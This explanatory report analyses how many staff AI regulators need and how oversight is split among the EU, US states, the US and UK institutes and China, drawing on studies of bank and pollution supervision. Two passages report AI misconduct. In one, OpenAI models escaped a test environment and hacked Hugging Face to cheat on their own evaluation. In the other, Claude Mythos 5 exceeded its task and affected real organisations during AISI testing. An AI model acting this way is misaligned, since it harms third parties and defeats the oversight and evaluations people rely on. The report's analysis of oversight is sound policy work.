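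Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) estimated something similar for American banks in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, using the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors recorded from 1998 to 2014 at about 770 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Supervising a bank that is 10% larger, to the same level of risk, takes only about 6% more hours. At that rate, splitting one bank into two equal halves would raise the hours needed by about a third, and splitting it into ten equal parts would multiply them by 2.5. The multiple for the ten-way split ranges from 1.7 to 3 depending on which of three measures of distress is used, and no real bank has been split this way. They also note that some of the saving may come from large banks being safer to begin with. Still, the estimate supports the idea that an industry with many firms needs more supervisors than a concentrated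 one of the same total size, although the number of supervisors needed grows much more slowly than the number of firms.

### Evidence from bank supervision

The effects of supervision are hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. A simple comparison can make supervision look useless or even harmful, much as hospitals look dangerous if you count only the deaths in them. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore looked for reasons a bank might get more or less attention that were unrelated to its own condition. One is that each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts has its own supervisors, so a bank gets less attention when others in its district need more.

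They found that doubling the hours spent on a bank cut its chance of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. Severe stress means failure or one of the two worst ratings on a five-point scale. For banks already rated 3 or worse, the reduction was about 8 points. Extra hours therefore help most at troubled firms, and a regulator that has to cover more firms with the same staff can limit the damage by protecting the time it spends on troubled ones.

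Bank supervision after 2008 is an unusually close parallel to new developers coming under a rule. Large firms such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley came under Federal Reserve supervision while many existing banks were getting into trouble. The number of supervisors grew by roughly half, but only gradually, and much of the added time went to the new firms. Hours spent on banks with less than $10 billion in assets fell by over 20%, after adjusting for size and risk. Risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that average bank distress during the crisis and its immediate aftermath would have been 10% lower if the Federal Reserve had started 2007 with its 2014 staff.

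The cuts fell mainly on small banks. As Eisenbach (2016) explained in an earlier summary of the research, when supervisors need more time to deal with distress elsewhere, they take it from small banks and not from large ones. That may be sensible where a large bank's failure could cause others to fail. If AI regulators did the same, small and new developers would lose scrutiny first, although regulators already know the least about them.

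A second study of the same districts used the fact that a bank of a given size may be one of the largest in its district or only mid-sized, depending on where its headquarters are. The five largest banks in each district get 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size elsewhere, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) matched these banks with similar ones that weren't among the largest in their districts. The more closely supervised banks had 15% to 25% lower ratios of non-performing loans, but were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues concede they couldn't observe the quality of supervision, and that some unmeasured advantage of being a district's biggest bank might explain part of the result.

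*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) examines a sudden loss of supervisors. In September 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that mostly financed home mortgages) in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two field agents remained, and they divided almost 500 institutions between them by geography. Normal supervision didn't return for about two years. The rules stayed the same, and the move was unrelated to anything the lenders had done, so this was close to an experiment.

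By the end of 1985, the affected lenders had increased the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points more than other lenders had. They also grew 15% to 21% faster on average over the two years. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, looked slightly better than other lenders', but only because of accounting tricks. Without these, it was worse by about one percentage point of assets. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute roughly 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of about $5.4 billion to the government's insurance fund.

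The Texas oil boom and bust does not seem to explain the additional risk-taking. Lenders in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risks than lenders in neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. Comparable commercial banks in the same five states had a different supervisor and showed no such change. The additional risk-taking also stopped when the other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week blitz in early 1986.

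Still, two agents for 500 institutions can provide almost no supervision, which is a much more extreme situation than a regulator going from 10 developers to 20. The staff who resigned also took their knowledge of particular lenders with them, whereas inspectors who take on new firms still know the old ones. So existing developers would probably behave less badly when new ones arrive than the study suggests.

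The case shows how a regulator's statistics can hide a decline in oversight. Examinations per institution fell by only 28%, but many of the remaining ones lasted part of a day instead of several days. Kandrac and Schlusche report in slides on the study that 43% of the district's examiners were trainees in 1984, compared with 22% nationally. In the model's terms, coverage (q) fell somewhat, and the chance that an examination would find anything (d) probably fell too. An AI regulator could similarly keep up its number of reviews by making them shallower.

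The lenders' risky investments grew steadily over two years, which fits the gradual version of the model better than the version with a sudden collapse, although a lender that abandons caution overnight still needs time to make bad loans. The case for a sudden collapse remains mostly theoretical. For example, *Social behaviors, enforcement, and tax compliance dynamics* (Davis, Hecht and Perkins, 2003) uses a mathematical model in which honest taxpayers barely react to weaker enforcement until it becomes very lax, and then cheating suddenly spreads.

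### Choosing whom to inspect

A regulator can choose which developers to inspect rather than picking them at random. From 2009 to 2011, researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to test whether more inspections would reduce pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, J-PAL's summary of the experiment, reports that they assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to get extra inspections and left inspections of the other 479 unchanged. Each plant in the first group got at least one inspection a year, with a 66% chance of another in each of the remaining three quarters. The regulator could not choose which plants in that group got the extra visits.

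This more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) think this is because the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses where to go, it inspects half of the plants less than once a year and may visit those it expects to be dirtiest ten times. They estimate that the inspections it chooses cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it has poor information about which plants pollute.

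This result shows that coverage alone is not an adequate measure of oversight. A regulator that examines 25% of releases may do better than one that examines 50%, if it picks the right ones. The result also suggests a limit to the opening model, which spread its 20 reviews evenly across all developers.

The economist Winston Harrington took targeting further in a 1988 model in which inspectors sort firms by their past record. Firms on a trusted list get few inspections. A firm caught violating the rules moves to a watch list, where it faces frequent inspections and heavier fines until it shows that it complies. Firms on the watch list comply to get off it, even when the expected fine alone would be too small to persuade them. But many start violating again once they are back on the trusted list. A regulator can therefore get a good deal of compliance, though not full compliance, from few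 inspections.

The regulator can do better if being on the watch list is itself costly. With 40 developers, the expected penalty in the original example is only 0.8g, which is too little to deter violations. Suppose a developer on the watch list has to wait for clearance before each release, and the delays cost it another g in total. A violator then stands to lose 5g instead of 4g, the expected loss rises to g, and all 40 developers comply. If nobody violates, the list stays empty and takes up no staff time. Where a few weeks' lead matters, delay could easily cost a developer more than the precaution. But the threat works only if the regulator could handle everyone who might be on the list at once. Nyborg and Telle found the same weakness in threats to prosecute.

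To target inspections, a regulator also needs information about which developers are most likely to break the rules. Factories that have polluted tend to keep polluting, and banks produce figures on their loans every quarter. A new AI developer has no record, and an older developer's record may cover models it has already replaced. Training compute and test scores can help a regulator identify the most capable models, but they are little help in identifying developers that neglect precautions. Whistleblowers and incident reports would help more.

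### Comparing developers with one another

More developers also give a regulator more to compare. Andrei Shleifer made a version of this argument about monopolies in 1985. A regulator that doesn't know what a local monopoly's costs should be can set its prices according to the costs of similar firms elsewhere. The firm then can't raise its price by wasting money, and it keeps whatever it saves. An AI regulator could likewise compare how much testing each developer does, or how often its safeguards fail, and ask the worst performers to explain themselves. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors who see many banks may also pass good practices from one to another.

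A regulator that oversees several developers can compare them with each other, but adding more developers soon improves the comparison very little. Suppose each developer reports one number, such as how often its safeguards fail, and every report contains a random error of the same size. If the regulator compares one developer with the average of n others, the variance of the difference is (1 + 1/n) times the variance of a single report. That factor is 2 with one other developer, 1.25 with four, 1.11 with nine and 1.03 with 39. Nearly all the improvement comes from the first ten developers, while the work of examining developers grows with each one added.

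In the opening example, comparing developers might also make each review more likely to find a violation. At most, this would raise the chance from 80% to 100%, and the limit from 32 developers to 40. Comparison would be more useful if it helped the regulator choose which developers to review. Even then, it can only identify developers that are worse than the rest. If all of them rely on a test that misses the same danger, their results will agree and comparing them won't reveal it.

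### Where AI differs from banks and factories

Harm from pollution adds up across plants, so a regulator that deals with the dirtiest ones has dealt with much of the problem. If the main worry about AI is a single catastrophe, one bad release among the 75% that nobody examined could outweigh everything the regulator achieved with the other 25%. The bank and factory results show that a stretched regulator can still reduce harm on average, which is less reassuring when the worry is a single catastrophe. This risk also strengthens the case for reviewing the most capable models every time and accepting thin coverage of the rest.

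The frontier of AI has perhaps seven developers, whereas Gujarat's regulator had at least 960 highly polluting plants to deal with and the Federal Reserve had hundreds of banks. A regulator could post a permanent inspector at each developer if it could hire people with the right skills. In the illustrative example, seven developers would use only 1,400 of the 2,000 staff-days.

Tests for AI are probably less reliable than examinations of a bank's loans, because testers often don't know in advance what a dangerous ability looks like. If a review finds 40% of violations instead of 80%, the limit falls from 32 developers to 16. A regulator with good tests but too few staff can hire more or let approved outside auditors do some of the work. Hiring helps much less if the tests are poor, because more reviews would mostly miss the same problems.

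The model also assumes that developers take precautions only out of fear of a penalty. Some would take them anyway, because their staff insist on it or an accident would ruin them, and those developers need fewer inspections. The savings and loan associations had less reason to be cautious, since a government fund covered most of the losses if their risky investments failed.

Competition could have the opposite effect. In the model, the gain from skipping a precaution is fixed, but a month's delay may hurt a developer more when it has 20 close rivals than when it has two. If the gain doubles while the penalty stays the same, the example regulator can deter 16 developers instead of 32. New developers would then make its job harder in two ways, by spreading its reviews across more developers and by giving each one more reason to cheat.

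## How AI oversight is divided among authorities and how much each can cover

Oversight of AI developers is split among several authorities, some of which can't compel a developer to do anything. The inspection model, by contrast, had a single regulator that could penalise any developer it caught. The table lists six of the authorities as of December 2026.

| Authority | Developers it covers | Staff or budget | Power to demand information or block a release | Enforcement so far |
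|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | 145 staff, including 38 on safety and 34 on compliance | Can demand documents and model access, fine up to 3% of global turnover, and restrict or recall a model | Information requests to over 30 companies, then further questions to two |
| California (Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General) | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Not public | Receives incident reports and risk summaries; can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation; can't block a release | No publicly known penalty |
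| New York (Department of Financial Services) | Much the same as California | Not public | Will receive incident reports; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million; no approval before release | None, because the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Developers that agree to testing | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2026; staff not public | None | Not a regulator |
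| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Developers that agree to testing | About £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | None | Not a regulator, but publishes some findings |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Generative AI services offered to the Chinese public | Not public | Can demand information and refuse registration, which keeps a service off the market | 346 services registered by March 2025; action against over 3,500 AI products in a 2025 campaign |

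The AI Office has the widest powers over models themselves. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, it held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still prefers to start with these.

According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the office's 145 staff work in six teams, and only the safety and compliance teams do much of the work of overseeing AI developers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36 rather than 38.

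The office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent out formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones, got additional questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, which is nearly one company for each member of the safety team. Reading all the answers and deciding which to doubt will take more work than sending the questions.

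By November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results independently. Fining a developer would take still more staff time, because under the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission must first share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear its reply.

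More staff may be coming. The Commission has asked for another 38 posts in the 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

California relies much more on developers to report on themselves. Under SB 53 they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also summarise the risks from using their models internally. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. A state can run this system with few staff, but it may depend on outsiders to notice violations. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards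 it had promised. OpenAI disputed this.

CAISI and AISI need a developer's consent to test its models, but a developer that consents can give them very good access. For example, AISI tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a version without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. However, a developer can refuse a test, and neither body can penalise it for a bad result.

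China's system covers by far the most products, but its check is much narrower. A company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion. Models used only inside a company need no registration. The official technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks the standard lists concern content, especially political content. China's hundreds of registrations show that a government can check many services before release when the check is short and standardised, but they are weak evidence that it could do the same with tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

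### What it takes to examine one developer closely

In October 2026, six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require the evaluators to redact some sensitive details but can't veto their conclusions. If all six work there full time, this one developer would take up six person-years of expert work a year.

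OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with four outside assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, or two person-years in total, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing or use by OpenAI's staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

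An examination takes far fewer resources if it only involves reading what a developer has written about itself. METR published one such review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Even with so little access, the reviewers concluded that the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend.

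The next table shows how many full-time staff it would take to examine every developer once a year at each of these depths. The time METR spent on the short review is not public, so the table assumes each author spent a month on it.

| Kind of examination | Staff per developer | 10 developers | 40 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short review of a developer's own report (three people for a month, assumed) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 10 |
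| Fixed-term team, like Apollo Research's at OpenAI (six people for four months) | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Permanent team, like METR's at Anthropic (six people all year) | 6 | 60 | 240 |

If the AI Office's 38 safety staff did nothing else, they could keep a permanent team at six developers, send a fixed-term team to 19, or write short reviews of 152. Even the 160 people Pour Demain recommends could keep permanent teams at only 26. The seven frontier developers on Sexton's list would need 42 people, so a modest increase in staff would be enough to watch today's frontier closely. Nothing the EU has proposed would be enough for 40 developers.

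These figures could be too high, since teams at different developers can share tests and methods, or too low, since each team examines only some of the risks. For example, Apollo Research's six people won't be checking whether OpenAI's models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic has evaluators other than METR, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). If every developer needed two specialist teams of six, 40 developers would need 480 people.

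The number of people also doesn't indicate how much they are allowed to see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. For example, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

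Good access can change an evaluator's conclusion. In November METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk report, on AI that automates AI research, this time with extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR adds that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too, so more evaluators wouldn't necessarily have settled the question.

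METR has also tried examining several developers in one exercise. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and a public one covering them all. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of after each release. This saves work if a few companies release many models, but not if the number of companies rises to 40.

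A shortage of experts may limit oversight before a shortage of money does. METR is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it can't send six people to every new developer without recruiting heavily. Newer evaluators could fill the gap, but someone would have to judge their competence. The AI Office is holding a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks whether a regulator should grade evaluators, which would add to the work of the same 38 people.

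### Forty developers and four authorities

Those staffing figures are for a single authority. If four authorities each examine every developer separately, 10 developers would require 40 examinations and 40 developers would require 160. At six people per examination, those 160 would take 960 staff. Even if the authorities only collect reports, 40 developers would have to maintain 160 reporting relationships in total, each with its own forms, deadlines and contacts.

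If 40 developers each reported to all four authorities, there would be 160 reporting links. The authorities would need far fewer links if they shared the reports they receive. With each developer reporting to one lead authority, and every pair of authorities agreeing to exchange reports, there would be 40 reporting links and six agreements, or 46 links in total. Each new developer would then add one link instead of four. However, each authority would have to trust the others to ask the right questions, and the law would have to let them pass on trade secrets.

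The figure of 160 is an upper limit, since no real law covers every developer. If the ten invented developers that illustrated the coverage rules, A to J, all did business in Europe and both states, the EU would cover eight of them and each state would cover four, making 16 relationships out of a possible 30. This kind of fragmentation produces both duplication and gaps, because all three authorities would cover the four largest developers, and none would cover the start-up that distils other companies' models or the firm that modifies an open-weight model.

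The laws also define incidents differently. Suppose thieves copy a developer's model weights and nobody gets hurt. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives the developer five days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious security breach of this kind. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so California might not hear about it. If someone did get hurt, the developer would have to report to both the AI Office and California, and from January to New York too, with a different deadline for each.

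Something similar may have happened in July 2026. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, got onto the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Both could be true if OpenAI notified the AI Office and nobody told Parliament, or if the notice came after the blog post.

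It is harder to say whether OpenAI had to report the hack, which made headlines around the world, to its home state of California. SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, and there is no sign that the hack injured anyone. It also requires them to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's model escaped from a test of something else, so a lawyer could argue either way.

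Oversight is also divided within the EU. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which spares developers from dealing with 27 national regulators. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that three kinds of authority share responsibility for the rules on labelling AI content and on banned uses. The AI Office handles a system if the same company made both the system and its underlying model, national authorities handle most others, and the European Data Protection Supervisor handles those that EU institutions use. Many national authorities were slow to start. By March 2026, only eight member states had named the contact point due the previous August.

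A separate EU law can also apply to the same product. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission enforces both this law and the AI Act, so its officials can at least share information without a treaty.

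### Whether federal law should replace state law

The obvious way to reduce the number of authorities in the US is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

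Supporters of preemption, including the Trump administration and much of the technology industry, argue that a developer shouldn't have to follow up to 50 sets of rules for a model it offers nationwide. The cost falls hardest on small companies, because a large one can spread the same legal work over far more revenue. Supporters also object that California can in effect set national policy, since few AI companies can afford to leave the state. Another reason for preemption is that the federal government has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, which a state emergency office can't easily get.

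Opponents reply that the states acted because Congress didn't. If a federal law overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without creating a regulator to replace them, American frontier developers would face less oversight than they do now. Opponents also worry that Congress may take years to revise a threshold that no longer covers the right models, and that the states could do nothing in the meantime.

The two sides don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation. In October 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who generally wants stricter rules, judged it stronger in some ways than an existing proposal called the Frontier Act, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have preempted so much state law. Earlier that year Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, declined to co-sponsor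 a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

The complaint about 50 different sets of state rules is still mostly a prediction for frontier safety. Two states have frontier safety laws, and New York rewrote its law to follow California's closely. The complaint is more convincing for AI law as a whole, because states have passed a wide variety of rules on subjects such as hiring software, chatbots for children and faked images. It would therefore justify preempting some state laws much more readily than others.

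Lawmakers can also reduce duplication without abolishing the state laws. A federal law can set a minimum that states are free to exceed, although developers would still face different rules in states that exceed it. Under SB 53, California's emergency office can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if it finds the federal rule at least as strict. Developers would then file one report, and California would keep its own law in case the federal rule ended. No equivalent federal rule exists yet.

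The most important question about preemption is whether it comes with a properly staffed federal regulator. With 40 developers, replacing two states with one federal authority would reduce the number of reporting relationships from 160 to 120. Removing the two states without replacing them would reduce it to 80, which would look even more efficient on paper. CAISI is the natural candidate for federal regulator, but it would need legal powers and probably many times its present budget.

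### What a second authority can add

Drawing on engineering, Martin Landau argued in a 1969 article on redundancy in public administration that duplication isn't always waste. An aircraft carries backup systems because two independent parts are much less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. If two authorities each miss 20% of violations, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

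Independence is hard to achieve in AI because authorities are likely to use similar tests and depend on the same few evaluators. Suppose each authority misses 20% of violations, half of which no existing test can detect. Adding a second authority then reduces the share missed to about 11%, rather than the 4% it would be if their misses were independent. The second authority would help more if it used different methods, such as interviewing staff while the first tested models.

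Having a second authority review the same releases is also most useful when there is enough staff to review every release once. Suppose that two authorities can each review 20 releases a year, that developers make 40, and that each review finds 80% of the violations in a release. If the authorities divide the releases between them, they find 80% of all violations. If each picks 20 at random without telling the other, they find 64%, because they review some releases twice and others not at all. If both review the same 20, perhaps because those developers are the best known, they find 48%. If developers made only 20 releases, one authority could review them all and find 80% of violations, and a second review of each release would raise that to 96%.

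This suggests dividing the less capable developers among authorities and having overlapping oversight of frontier developers. Today's authorities already overlap in overseeing frontier developers, but they have no comparable arrangement for dividing up the rest.

AISI's test of Mythos 5 shows what an extra examiner can contribute. In nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond its assigned task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published a report in August 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own investigation in October. Companies and regulators elsewhere could learn from both, even though AISI has no power over them.

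The same case shows a risk of overlap that doesn't arise with Landau's aircraft. The test itself caused the trouble, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI no longer does this by default. If four authorities each run dangerous tests on the same model, there are more chances for a test to go wrong and more copies of sensitive information that could be stolen.

Authorities may also do less if they expect others to do the work. The political scientist Michael Ting (2003) showed with a mathematical model that this can make several agencies sharing a task perform worse than one. An AI regulator with many developers to oversee and few staff would be especially tempted to skip a model that AISI had already tested, even if AISI had tested only its hacking ability.

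Another argument for keeping several authorities is that states can try different rules and learn from the results. After a year or two, it should be possible to see whether New York's 72-hour reporting deadline or California's 15-day deadline produces more useful reports. It will be much harder to tell which state's rules make AI safer, because the same developers must obey both laws and usually offer the same models in both states, so no group follows only one set of rules.

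In a 2012 *Harvard Law Review* article, Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that overlapping authorities often do better to coordinate than to merge. Agencies can consult each other before acting, sign agreements on who does what, or write rules jointly. In one of their examples, two federal agencies had separate powers over cars' fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions, and California had its own standards. In 2010 the agencies issued joint rules, and California agreed to treat compliance with them as compliance with its own standards. Carmakers could then build one fleet for the whole country, and no authority gave up its legal powers.

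AI regulators could copy this by agreeing on one incident form or accepting each other's tests. Each authority would have to spend time on meetings that it could have spent on examinations. The car agencies also had the White House pushing them to agree. That kind of help seems unlikely between California and the current administration, which wants to override state laws.

### Joining up across borders

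No authority can require the EU, the US, Britain and China to coordinate their oversight of AI, so governments have begun with technical cooperation. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Its members include the US, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The network has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation, a more modest aim than common regulation.

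The network's most practical work is joint testing. In an early trial, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Regulators can't rely on each other's tests until they solve this problem. Around the same time, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A joint test can spare a developer from hosting two teams while still involving each government's own experts.

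Political agreements have mostly been looser. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on AI. This group is wider than the network but has no inspectors of its own. According to Uuk, the EU is also pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes the Democrats' victory in the US midterms will make agreement easier. The open letter he describes asks European leaders to support Canada's idea of an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

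Britain made the latest proposal on 30 November. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20's main advantage over the existing network is that it includes both the US and China. But it also includes governments that disagree about almost everything in AI policy, so general principles are more likely than common inspections.

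Of the subjects on Burnham's list, incident disclosure seems the easiest place to save work. Governments would need a common definition of an incident, a common form and a rule about who may see the reports, but they wouldn't have to agree on which models are too dangerous to release. But if the Compact merely obliges every developer to report to every government, it will add to the paperwork. With 40 developers and 20 governments, that would create 800 reporting links, whereas a single shared register would need 60, one for each developer and one for each government.

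## Why agreement on a shared standard takes longer with more participants

A common incident form or a shared register saves work only once the people who will use it agree on what goes in it. Agreement takes time for at least four reasons: the participants have to talk to one another, some may be able to block the result, they have reasons to hide what they really want, and what they want may conflict. Adding participants lengthens all four delays, though not equally, and some are much easier to remove than others.

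### Talking to everyone

Hardly anyone would negotiate a shared standard in pairs, because dealing with one central body, such as a regulator or a standards organisation, requires far fewer links. If every developer had to discuss the standard separately with every other, n developers would need n(n−1)/2 conversations, which is 10 for 5 developers, 190 for 20 and 1,225 for 50. With a central body, they would need only 5, 20 or 50 links. The number of pairs is therefore a weak argument that large groups can't agree, although people often use it as one.

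A central body doesn't remove all the extra work. Suppose it calls a meeting and gives each party five minutes to comment on a draft. The meeting would take 25 minutes with five parties and more than four hours with 50. Since everyone has to listen to all the comments, the total time spent rises from about 2 person-hours to 208. In practice, many of the 50 would have nothing new to say, and those who agreed could share a spokesperson.

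### When anyone can block the draft

Suppose each party has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others, and the draft needs everyone's consent. The chance that all n parties accept is 0.95ⁿ, or 77% with 5 parties, 36% with 20 and 8% with 50. If the organisers kept submitting new drafts with the same odds, they would need 13 drafts on average to satisfy 50 parties.

Real developers' decisions are correlated because they hear the same objections, hire the same law firms and copy one another. If 20 developers form two blocs of ten and each bloc always votes together, the draft has a 90% chance of passing instead of 36%. Negotiators also learn from a rejected draft, so the next one should have a better chance. For both reasons, the calculation usually overstates the difficulty of agreement.

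Treating developers' decisions as independent overestimates the chance of agreement when their interests are opposed. If every possible wording leaves exactly one of 20 developers worse off, and that developer objects, each developer might still accept 95% of drafts, but no draft would satisfy all of them.

The obvious remedy is to stop requiring unanimity. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off. Requiring more people's consent makes a decision take longer, because each holdout can demand something in return, but it also makes it harder for a majority to impose a decision that harms everyone else. The best rule keeps the combined burden of bargaining and harmful decisions as low as possible. Bargaining gets harder in larger groups, so they have a stronger reason to settle for less than unanimity.

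| Parties | Chance that all accept | Chance that at least 90% accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 77% |
| 20 | 36% | 92% |
| 50 | 8% | 96% |

With a 90% threshold, the largest group is the most likely to pass the draft because a few objections can no longer block it, whereas in a group of five, 90% still means everyone. But two of 20 developers could then face a rule they had voted against. If those two had the most capable models, they would be the developers the standard most needed to cover. Outvoted developers can also leave a voluntary agreement, so a lower threshold works best where a law or an earlier contract binds them.

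### Hidden information

A group can also fail to agree on something that would benefit it as a whole. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each member privately knows how much it would gain or lose from a yes. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the project is worthwhile overall.

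Suppose a group of developers is considering a joint safety-testing laboratory that would cost $1 million per member. Each developer is equally likely to value the lab at $3 million or at nothing, and only that developer knows which. Nobody can make a developer pay more than the lab is worth to it.

With two developers, a simple scheme works. They build the lab if at least one says it values the lab. If only one says so, it pays the whole $2 million, and if both do, they pay $1 million each. A developer that values the lab gains $1.5 million on average by admitting it. If it lied, it would get a free lab half the time and no lab the other half, for the same average gain. Since lying gains a developer nothing, the lab gets built whenever it is worthwhile.

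With 40 developers, one developer's answer almost never changes whether the lab is built, so a developer that values the lab is tempted to say it doesn't and let the others pay. The organisers can get honest answers only by making each answer matter more, which means refusing to build unless an unusually large number say yes. On average, 20 of the 40 value the lab, and 14 would be enough to make it worthwhile. But under the best possible scheme, the organisers build it only if at least 26 say yes, or occasionally 25.

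| Developers | Chance that the lab is worthwhile | Best achievable chance of building it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
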